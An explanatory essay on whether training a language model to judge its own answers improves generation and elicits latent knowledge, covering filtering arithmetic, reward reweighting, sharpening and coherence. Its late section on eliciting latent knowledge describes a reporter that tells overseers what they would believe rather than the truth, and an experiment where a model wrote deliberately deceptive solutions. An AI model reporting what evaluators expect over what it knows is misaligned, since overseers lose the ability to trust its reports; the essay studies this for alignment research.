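# Whether learning to verify answers improves what a language model generates and draws out its latent knowledge

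## Judging an answer, producing one, and knowledge left unexpressed

A user can ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about the same fact in two ways. The user can ask "What is the capital of France?", which the model should answer with a name, or "Is Paris the capital of France?", which it should answer with yes or no. Producing an answer without seeing any candidates is called generation. Judging whether a given answer is correct is called verification, and a model that does this is called a verifier. A model may be better at one than the other, and the difference between how well it verifies answers and how well it generates them is called the generation-verification gap.

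Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the Paris example to define two kinds of failure. A model fails at generation when it answers "London", an error usually called a hallucination. It fails at verification when it rejects the true statement that the capital is Paris or accepts the false one that the capital is London. A model might answer "London" yet accept Paris and reject London when a user proposes them. Such a model contains information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, but the process that produces its answers does not use it. Information that a model stores but does not express in its ordinary answers is called latent knowledge.

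Accepting "Paris" once proves little, because a verifier that accepts every answer would accept it too. A fair test also needs plausible wrong answers, because "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". If nine in ten of the proposed answers are right, a verifier that accepts everything scores 90 per cent, and Davidson and colleagues count only what a verifier scores above that baseline. Generation has no such baseline, since a blind guess at a capital city is nearly always wrong. Subtracting a raw generation score from a raw verification score therefore overstates the gap between the two abilities.

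A model can also answer correctly and then judge its answer wrong. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. They proposed training a model until its answers and verdicts match. Such agreement training uses no outside labels, meaning correctness labels from reference answers, people or programs. But a model that wrongly answers "London" and then affirms that answer also agrees with itself, so agreement training can improve the answers only if the judgements carry some information about which answers are right.

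### How a model's probabilities become answers

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next word, and once "Charles" stands in the text it gives a high probability to "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

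P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the words of the answer. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.6, and "Darwin" has 0.9 when it follows "Charles", the full name has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Sampling chooses each next word at random in proportion to its probability, so repeating a question can produce different answers. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next word. Neither method fully reveals a model's knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that choosing word by word can miss the most probable complete answer, and that a correct answer often has several wordings. If a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "New York City", 0.20 to "NYC" and 0.30 to "Boston", "Boston" is its most probable single answer, although the correct city has a combined probability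 of 0.45.

Verification also uses next-word probabilities. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and a request for "True" or "False", and the experimenter compares the probabilities of those two words. Jurafsky and Martin use the same method to decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The probability of "Paris" after the open question and the probability of "True" after the proposed answer "Paris" come from different prompts, and the arithmetic doesn't tie one to the other. This is why a single network can differ in how well it produces answers and how well it judges them.

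Researchers measure how much repeated sampling can find with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives the correct answers to a question a total probability of p, called its coverage of that question, then k independent samples include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, 64 samples include a correct answer 73 per cent of the time. When p is one in a million, even 1,000 samples include one only about one time in a thousand. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@64 as a measure of how much a model can get right at all. Pass@k means little where guessing is easy, because ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

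All of these are outward signals, whereas a probe uses a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the numbers inside the network as it processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which a scoring method gives the correct answer the higher score. If the question is the capital of France, "Paris" and "the city of Paris" against "London" and "NYC" make four pairs, and a method that orders three of them correctly measures a knowledge of 0.75. External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while internal methods, such as probes, may use the activity inside it. A model has hidden knowledge when some internal method ranks answers better than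 every external method does. The probe's training data must exclude the facts under test, because the probe could otherwise learn them there.

Hidden knowledge is a stricter notion than latent knowledge. Suppose a model outputs "London" when asked for the capital of France, but assigns a high probability to "True" when asked whether the answer is Paris. It has latent knowledge of the capital, but does not necessarily have hidden knowledge, because that probability is itself an outward signal.

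Training changes all these probabilities. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and makes the responses in it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A program can supply the reward when a task has a clear right answer, as in mathematics. The model's own judgment of its answers can also supply it, without outside labels. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to where a gain came from. Li and Liu (2026) stress in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the fine-tuning objective is the same whether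 its examples come from people, from a search procedure or from samples that a verifier has filtered.

### Facts, search and taste

Researchers write of "the" generation-verification gap in settings that have little in common. Davidson and colleagues separate three.

For facts, the gap between judging an answer and producing one is the gap between recognition and recall, which psychologists have long studied in human memory. People find it harder to remember a name than to pick it from a list. The two tasks also differ in form for a language model, which chooses between two words when it judges an answer but chooses from its whole vocabulary at each step when it produces one, and can go wrong at any step. Davidson and colleagues plant invented facts in models because researchers can score facts objectively and trace a model's ability to state one back to particular training sentences.

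The computational gap is between searching for a solution and checking it. One of the tasks that Li and colleagues use starts from the identity 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number on the left that makes the total 52. Finding the change means trying each position, while checking a proposal, say 1×19 + 3×11, takes two multiplications and an addition. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems generating a solution is provably harder than checking one. They base this on the distinction between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. That overstates what complexity theory has established, since nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, say only that complexity theory may explain the gap. They add that finding a language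 model's most probable complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Outcomes here are as measurable as in the factual case, but the skill behind them seems to draw on many scattered training examples, so it is hard to trace to a source.

The aesthetic gap concerns quality. People can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and a language model may likewise prefer a stronger model's text to its own without being able to match it. Quality has no reference answer, and the preference presumably comes from even more diffuse training data.

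A result on one of these need not hold for another, because the verifier needs something different each time. To judge a claim about who governs a small town, a model must have at least a trace of the fact; if the name never appeared in training, checking cannot produce it. To judge the sum above, a model needs only arithmetic, so it can confirm a solution it never stored. If a model improves on puzzles by learning from its own checks, that is therefore little evidence that it holds unexpressed facts. Matters of taste are hard to score, because a higher score may mean better writing or only a closer match to the judge's preferences. Many real tasks mix the three, as when a question requires several facts and a chain of reasoning to join them.

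### Four explanations of a gain

If a model answers more questions correctly after being trained on judgements of answers, there are four different things that could explain the improvement.

| Explanation | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | The model starts to state correct answers that it stored but almost never gave | A novelist's name that a thousand samples failed to turn up becomes the usual answer |
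| Reweighting, also called sharpening | Probability moves towards answers that the model already gave fairly often | The right name rises from three samples in ten to eight |
| Reformatting | Layout, length or stopping behaviour improves, and the content stays as it was | The model used to reach 42 and then ramble past the length limit; now it stops at 42 |
| New learning from outside labels | The labels bring in information that the model lacked | A label marks "Canberra" as correct for a model that had stored only "Sydney" |

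A single training run can produce all four at once, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model fails the task either way, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. The use of outside labels does not distinguish the two either. "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2×2" are all defensible replies to "What is 2+2?", and one labelled example may be enough to show which kind the questioner wants, in which case the label points to an ability the model already had.

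Donoway and colleagues also give a reason to expect reformatting early in training. An answer format, such as opening with "The answer is", contains little information, so a model learns it quickly, while learning to fill in the right answer takes more data. They recommend scoring only the words of the answer itself, so that quick gains from learning the format are not mistaken for more correct answers.

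Reweighting has a simple mathematical form when training keeps the model close to where it began. In Li and Liu's version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the training resists change. If a correct answer starts at 2 per cent and a wrong one at 60, the reward must multiply the odds between them by more than thirty to make the correct answer more likely than the wrong one. The model can then seem to have suddenly acquired a skill, even though 64 samples would probably have included the correct answer before any training.

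Whether this counts as eliciting knowledge is disputed. Li and Liu say it does. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce within a practical budget of sampling and search, elicitation as reweighting within that support, and creation as changing the support. Their definition has an odd consequence for facts. If a model stores a name but would not produce it in any realistic number of samples, training that brings the name out counts as creation, even if a probe had already found the name inside the network. Huang and colleagues also treat sharpening as a way to extract hidden knowledge, because a model's own scores can favour good answers that are hard to find by generating. However, an answer that already appears in three samples out of ten is hardly unexpressed. The definition by Gekhman and colleagues supports this objection, because it classes a model's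 word probabilities as external, so moving towards answers that already have high probability draws on nothing hidden.

The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what training does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two views of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards: that it surfaces abilities left over from pretraining, and that it builds new ones, for instance by joining simple skills into chains of reasoning the model did not produce before. According to *KARL* (2026), if training only reweights answers the model could already produce, success on the first attempt should rise while success over many attempts stays about level. If the model has learned to solve new problems, success should rise at every number of attempts. A rise over many attempts is therefore evidence against pure reweighting, but it does not show whether training drew out existing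 knowledge or taught the model something new, since both would produce answers that sampling used to miss. The same rise would also appear if the model's answers had only become readable to the grader.

### Supervision when people cannot check

These distinctions matter in practice to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. Most training depends on someone or something outside the model that can tell good answers from bad ones. As models take on work that people cannot reliably check, these outside labels become scarce or wrong, and the model's own judgement may be the best supervision left. Extraction would then be far more useful than reformatting, and new learning from outside labels would not help, because those labels would be missing. Relying on the model's judgement also assumes that its verdicts reflect what it has stored about the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned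 Training* (2026) describes the worry behind the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: a model may track the truth internally while its outputs suit whatever an evaluator can observe. A verdict of "True" is also an output, so the same worry applies to it. If a model's verdicts have come to follow what a human reviewer would believe, training its answers to match them will make it more consistent without drawing out what it has stored about the truth.

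## What theory says agreement training can and cannot do

The simplest form of agreement training fine-tunes a model on only those of its own answers that it judges correct. How much the model improves depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How much a filter can gain

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time. As a verifier, it accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 sampled answers, it accepts 24 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 63 per cent of the 38 accepted answers are right. If fine-tuning on the accepted answers makes the model produce right and wrong answers in the same proportion, its accuracy more than doubles without any outside labels.

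Now suppose the verifier shares the generator's errors and accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers. It still passes 24 right answers, but 42 wrong ones come with them, and only 36 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A simple rule covers both cases:

odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The ratio in brackets is 4 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At 1 the filter has no effect, and below 1 it makes the results worse. Shared errors are a danger here because the same weights produce the answers and the verdicts. Training on text that often mentions Sydney alongside Australia can make a model more likely to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, and also more likely to judge that answer "True".

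Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as this gain from filtering. Write f for the generator, g for the verifier and J(f) for the average quality of f's answers, which is simply accuracy when answers are right or wrong. Reweighting gives each answer y to a question x a new probability:

f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score that g gives to y)

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

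The function w turns a score into a weight, which for a filter is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In self-verification, f and g are the same model. The two verifiers above have gaps of 33 and 6 percentage points. The gap is a different measure from a verification score minus a generation score. A model could judge other people's answers very well and still have no gap on its own answers if it fails to notice its own mistakes.

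The reweighting works on each question separately, so its effect depends on how the model's right answers are spread across questions. An accuracy of 30 per cent can mean that the model gets each question right three times in ten, or that it always gets 30 per cent of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the second case, the filter still produces a training set in which 63 per cent of the answers are right, because it throws out most of the answers to the questions the model gets wrong. But it never replaces a wrong answer to a question with a right one, so the gap is zero. Song and colleagues therefore list variation among a model's answers as a condition for self-improvement, along with an informative verifier and a training step that faithfully copies the reweighted answers.

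If that last step copies the filtered answers imperfectly, the trained model does worse than those answers. It can also do better, for instance because fine-tuning has taught it the answer format that a benchmark requires. That gain would come from reformatting, so Song and colleagues measure the gap before any training.

### Measurements on mathematics, trivia and sudoku

Their experiments used base models (pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Some judgements came from the probability the model gave the word "Correct". In others, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict, or it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

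On school-level mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and harder ones (MATH), the smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, under nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did gain, and with scored reasoning their relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the distance left to a perfect score, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts the same as one from 40 to 70. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining computation, although each model family includes only a handful of sizes. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend, so larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors but did not necessarily gain more points.

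A model's own judgement limits how much it gains from filtering its answers, as swapping verifiers shows. When the smallest Qwen-2 model, which has half a billion weights, filtered its own mathematics answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct", it gained 3.4 points. With the 72-billion-weight model as verifier, it gained 24.9 points. The large model gained only 2.4 points from filtering its own answers, and lost 4.1 when the smallest model filtered them. A good generator's remaining mistakes are hard to spot, and a weak verifier rejects too many of the generator's right answers.

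Factual questions and puzzles gave very different results. The table shows the Qwen-2 models' results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gain from filtering | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gain from filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
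| 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues had expected the factual result, because they think a model that has learned a fact can state it, so checking adds little. The sudoku result surprised them more. Checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, but only the largest models benefited from this, roughly tripling their accuracy. The other models apparently could not do the checking. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that most models saw plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but very little checked sudoku.

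The factual result does not rule out that models hold facts they don't express. The filter used the probability of "Correct" to choose among answers the model had sampled, so it would miss a name that the model stored but never sampled.

Repeating the cycle soon stops helping. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of filtering and training, at a similar rate for every model size. Under the odds rule, a ratio of 4 would take a model from 30 per cent to 63, then 87, then 96, but only if the verifier made fresh mistakes each time. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, and after one round of training most of the remaining wrong answers are ones it accepts. If its verdicts never varied, the second round would gain nothing. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" came close to this, with almost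 no gap left after the first round.

Combining different ways of judging answers helps for the same reason. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the judgments from three methods correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.39). Keeping only the answers that passed every filter increased the gain. If two filters made independent errors, their ratios would multiply.

As the rounds went on, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, which fits reweighting and counts against extraction. Song and colleagues suspect that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and was trained to stop producing them. The 7- and 14-billion-weight models also improved in the first round by more than their measured gap, because they learned the required format. Before training, their scores were higher under a lenient grader that looked for the answer anywhere than under a strict one that demanded the required layout.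 After one round, the two graders agreed. If only the scores before and after training had been compared, this part of the gain would have looked like better judgement.

### Why an answer needs some probability to begin with

Reinforcement learning replaces the filter with a reward, and usually adds a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. For a single question, training then seeks the probabilities π that maximise

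Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones.

To find the maximum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the best possible π no such move can help, so the quantity R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Calling that common value c and rearranging gives log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = (R(y) − c)/β, and therefore

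π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reweighting rule that Li and Liu use, and it shows why coverage matters. If an answer's old probability is zero, so is the new one, however large the reward. A filter has the same limit, since it too multiplies the old probability by a weight.

Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the formula allows even a very unlikely answer to become the usual one if β is small enough. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, and the verifier gives it a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. With β at 0.1, the reward multiplies the correct answer's odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2 per cent. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the answer becomes almost certain.

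Finding such a rare correct answer is the harder obstacle, because training can reward only the answers it samples and will hardly ever sample one this rare. Loosening the penalty is also risky, because if the verifier mistakenly accepts a one-in-a-million wrong answer, that answer gets the same boost. The rarer the answers training tries to reach, the fewer false acceptances it can tolerate, because there are many more rare wrong answers than rare right ones.

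The coverage limit can be avoided because a network uses the same weights for every question, whereas the derivation assumes that the answers to each question can change independently. Suppose a model tends to answer questions about capitals with the country's largest city. For Turkey and Brazil, it sometimes samples "Ankara" and "Brasília". The verifier accepts these answers and rejects "Istanbul" and "São Paulo". Training on these verdicts could weaken the general habit of naming the largest city. "Canberra" might then become the model's usual answer for Australia, which would count as extraction even though no sample for that question had ever contained it.

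How far such learning transfers depends on what the questions have in common. Errors about capitals may have a single cause. Questions about the names of two obscure mayors have much less in common, although training could still improve some general way of turning stored facts into answers. If the verifier's errors follow a pattern, shared weights can also spread them to other questions. Only experiments can show how much transfer to expect, because the per-question formula does not determine it.

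### Sharpening towards the model's favourite answer

Huang and colleagues analyse the case in which the reward is the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. The formula above then makes the new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 60 per cent, the right one at 30 and a third at 10. With β at 0.5 the power is 3, and training changes these probabilities to about 89, 11 and less than 1 per cent, so the model becomes more certain but less accurate. If the right answer had started at 60 per cent, the same training would have raised it to about 89. Rewarding agreement with the majority of a model's samples also favours whichever answer was most likely at the start.

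Sharpening therefore helps only where a model's most probable complete answer is right more often than the answers it now gives. Huang and colleagues assume that it is, and study how hard it is to reach that answer. They measure the difficulty by averaging 1/π₀(y*) over questions, where π₀(y*) is the probability the model gives to its most probable answer, y*, before sharpening. If that probability is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, the average is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

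They then prove that, for some families of models, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to this average. Sampling many answers, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this lower bound, provided the trained network can represent the filtered answers. Training doesn't have to put all the probability on the most probable answer, because greedy decoding is certain to find that answer once its probability is above one half.

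Their analysis also formalises the escape through shared structure. An algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers can use what it learns from them to predict the scores of others. In the simplest case, the model's preference for an answer is a linear function of d known features. The number of samples needed then depends on d instead of coverage, which can save an exponential amount of work. The result assumes that the model's favourite answer leads every other answer by a fixed factor, and that the algorithm can look up the probability of any answer, sampled or not. The algorithm still searches for the original model's favourite, so exploration makes that answer easier to find but doesn't correct it if it is wrong.

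Huang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science tasks, and kept the most probable answer. On every task, this beat greedy decoding for at least one model, and in every pairing of model and task, correct samples tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. However, drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse. The most probable answer was then often a short one that skipped the reasoning, since each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

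Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. Relative to greedy decoding, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19 per cent on MATH, 12 per cent on logic problems and 2 per cent on school mathematics. The experimenters trained only on pairings that had already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run, so these figures are on the favourable side. None of the tasks asked for an obscure fact without giving options to choose from. The experiments support reweighting for reasoning problems but do not show whether sharpening can bring out stored facts.

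### When judging is simpler than producing

A model can identify which answer it favours by computing each answer's probability. A separate skill of judging answers could do more, if it is easier to learn than answering. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reaches this idea from a puzzle about training on human preferences. Given pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, developers can adjust the model directly to favour the preferred answers, or they can train a reward model on the same pairs and use it to score new samples in reinforcement learning. Using a reward model can only lose information about what people preferred, yet it usually works better than direct training.

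Swamy and colleagues prove that training with or without a reward model leads to the same model if reward models and generators can represent the same set of functions and training always finds the exact optimum. They then compared the two routes on summaries of online posts, using the same starting model, data and optimiser, and the route through the reward model still performed better. Nearly tripling the number of posts on which the model practised barely changed the result, which suggests that extra practice data does not explain the advantage.

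One proposal is that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a procedure for writing one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model learns the rule quickly. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among generators that are best by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible generators. The argument requires that the judging rule is simpler, that training favours simple functions, and that reinforcement learning gets close to the best generator for the learned reward.

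The experiments fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the generator chose among summaries about as well as full-sized ones, so judging did seem to be the simpler task. Swamy and colleagues also built two tasks on which the advantage should vanish. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them took hardly more planning than judging them, and the gain shrank to at most about one percentage point. In the other, summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary, and the gain disappeared. A verifier for this score would have to store the reference summary of every post, and a model that had stored them could generate summaries by copying them.

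Isolated facts resemble the ROUGE task, since a verifier has to store the name of a town's mayor to check it, and a generator needs nothing more. Swamy and colleagues did not test facts, but their argument predicts a small gap between verification and generation for facts and a larger one for puzzles, much as the results on Natural Questions and sudoku suggest. The argument does not address the gap between recognition and recall that Davidson and colleagues study, since the same stored name may be easier for a network to use in judging an answer than in producing one.

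The argument also gives only limited support to agreement training. The reward models learned from preferences supplied by people or a stronger model, so they passed on outside labels. In agreement training, nobody teaches the verifier the rule, so it must have learned it already. Swamy and colleagues found that a generator's own implied scores could pick out better summaries from its samples, but a separately trained reward model ranked the samples considerably better.

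### Agreement across many questions

Each method so far scores an answer to one question at a time. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose that successful self-improvement depends on how well a model's answers to many questions fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where a₁ is the answer to the first question, and the model predicts each later answer after seeing the earlier questions and answers as examples. A set is coherent if each answer makes the others easier to predict.

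The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most probable answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person chooses sauces for a burger and for fries. The probability of mayonnaise on both is 0.3. Otherwise, the person picks mustard or something else for the burger and, independently, ketchup or something else for the fries, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most likely pair, even though mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food considered separately, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative.

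Checking every possible combination of answers would take far too long. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling: they pick one question at random, sample a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this procedure comes to favour coherent sets of answers. Debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other's, is the same procedure with two questions. Several other methods of training without labels have closely related goals.

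Qiu and colleagues study why coherent answers might be true. They consider a learner with some labelled questions and many unlabelled ones. The learner scores each set of answers by how well it matches the labels, minus a penalty for being improbable under a prior (a starting view of which sets of answers are likely), and picks the set with the highest score. The paper proves a lower bound on the learner's accuracy and shows that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that the true answers come from. Qiu and colleagues recommend a pretrained model as the best prior available.

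The theorem gives agreement training only limited support. It concerns the worst case, at very small probabilities of failure, and Qiu and colleagues stress that a method that raises a lower bound may not be the best in practice. They have not compared coherence with other penalties. The definition also assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. Most importantly, the proven result includes labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result, and they support this with an informal argument.

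Using a pretrained model as the prior also assumes that what people write is close to the truth, because the model approximates human text. That text is close to the truth on some questions and far from it on others. Where people are consistently wrong, the most coherent answers under this prior may be wrong too.

A small experiment gives some support to the method. It used a Llama model with one billion weights, which stayed fixed while the model's own answers served as examples in its prompt. Over 40 rounds, accuracy on sets of 100 school mathematics problems rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average across each run's best round was 45.9 per cent. On problems not used in the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4 per cent on the same benchmark with a different prompt, so a better prompt alone might have produced some of the rise.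 Without a safeguard, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of poor answers, so the experimenters gave the original prompt and the current one equal weight when sampling.

### What a judgement tracks

The filtering rule, the reward formula and the coherence score all take the model's judgement as given. If that judgement follows something other than the truth, they spread that just as well. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how ordinary training could produce such a judgement.

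"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the model, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the model correctly predicts the resulting footage, it must somehow represent the trick, even though the footage looks fine to a person. The owners want to ask the model whether the diamond is still there, so they train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal activity. They can supply correct training answers only for scenes they understand.

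Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer in every scene that people understand, so they have the same training error, and training on these scenes cannot select for the honest one. They differ only when the camera has been fooled in a way that no person would notice, which is when the owners need the truth. If the people labelling the scenes make even a few mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

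Penalising complicated reporters does not reliably solve the problem, because translation could be more complicated than simulation. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but translating could be harder still if the system represents the world in terms very unlike human ones. Christiano and colleagues reject any training strategy for which they can describe one plausible case of failure. Their argument therefore shows that good training scores do not guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often training would produce a simulator.

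Agreement training needs no human labels, but the model's verdicts may still follow common belief. The model learned when to write "True" after a statement from text that people wrote, and often from later training on human ratings as well.

Suppose common belief is right on 90 of 100 questions. Before training, the model correctly answers 70 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10. When it judges whether an answer is correct, it always follows common belief. If agreement training succeeds completely, the model will answer all 90 correctly and all 10 wrongly. Its score will rise from 75 to 90, which looks like a success at drawing out knowledge. But it will have lost the five correct answers that people would have rejected, which were the only ones from which they could have learned something they did not already believe.

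The best reply to this worry appeals to consistency. A false answer that satisfies a reader by itself may still contradict the model's other answers. Christiano and colleagues themselves consider training a reporter on many related scenes and penalising patterns of answers that do not fit together. A simulator that treats each scene separately would report a theft where the trick is visible and deny it in a nearly identical scene where the trick is hidden. Since it could not predict which scenes the trainers would compare, keeping its answers consistent might take more computation than answering truthfully. Qiu and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection that training for coherence could produce a consistent set of false answers. They argue that pretraining has exposed the model to so many facts that most such sets will conflict with some of them.

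They also offer some evidence from an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and, when instructed, convincing but incorrect ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion weights gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them one by one. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much solutions to related problems helped to predict each other. This suggests that a judge too weak to follow the mathematics could still detect a sign of deception. However, GPT-5 was instructed to deceive, and a model trained to pass this test might learn to produce falsehoods that support one another.

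This reply is strong against isolated falsehoods but weaker against a consistent set of mistaken beliefs, because a simulator that reproduces one person's whole picture of the world will be about as consistent as that picture. Christiano and colleagues raise a more direct counterexample, a reporter that computes which answers will look consistent across many scenes and gives those. Rewarding reporters for more varied answers fails in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center, which made the original argument, says in its follow-up *ELK prize results* that a reporter could use the model's internal state merely as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would find possible. Agreement training that compares each answer with a single verdict makes no use of consistency across questions, so this reply does not defend it.

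Researchers can test part of the dispute by choosing questions that most people get wrong but whose answers are known, then comparing how often a model's verdicts and its own answers are correct. If the verdicts are correct more often, the model has knowledge that agreement training could draw out, even where most people are wrong. This would be only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can yet check, because the verdicts might follow expert opinion on the known cases and still fail where experts are mistaken.

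## Measurements of knowledge that models hold but do not state

When a model answers a question wrongly, the right answer is sometimes only a place or two lower in its ranking of possible next words. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. They measured how often the right answer appears among a model's most probable next tokens. Their main example is Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, answering questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The right answer was the model's top token on 17.2 per cent of questions and among its top five on 57.9 per cent. Tao and colleagues concluded that models store far more facts than their answers suggest.

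A correct answer among a model's top five may be a guess. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, but has learned only that Seattle, Olympia, Spokane, Tacoma and Vancouver are cities there, and gives each a probability of 20 per cent. Olympia is then in the top five, though the model has no information about which of the cities is the capital.

The scoring rule also made matches easy, because a token counted if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer. Some leniency is necessary, since models split names into pieces and "Olymp" should count for "Olympia". But the rule also lets "the" count for "Netherlands" and "Boston" for "Washington". When the top 100 tokens counted, Llama-3-8B scored 90.5 per cent on the most popular subjects and 87.1 per cent on the most obscure ones, while the accuracy of its answers fell by almost half, from 9.8 to 5.1 per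 cent. Tao and colleagues take the similar scores to mean that models remember obscure facts but fail to state them. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, since they have little to do with how famous a subject is. The figure of 57.9 per cent is also doubtful, because the paper's detailed results for the same model and the top five tokens range from 36.9 to 48.3 per cent.

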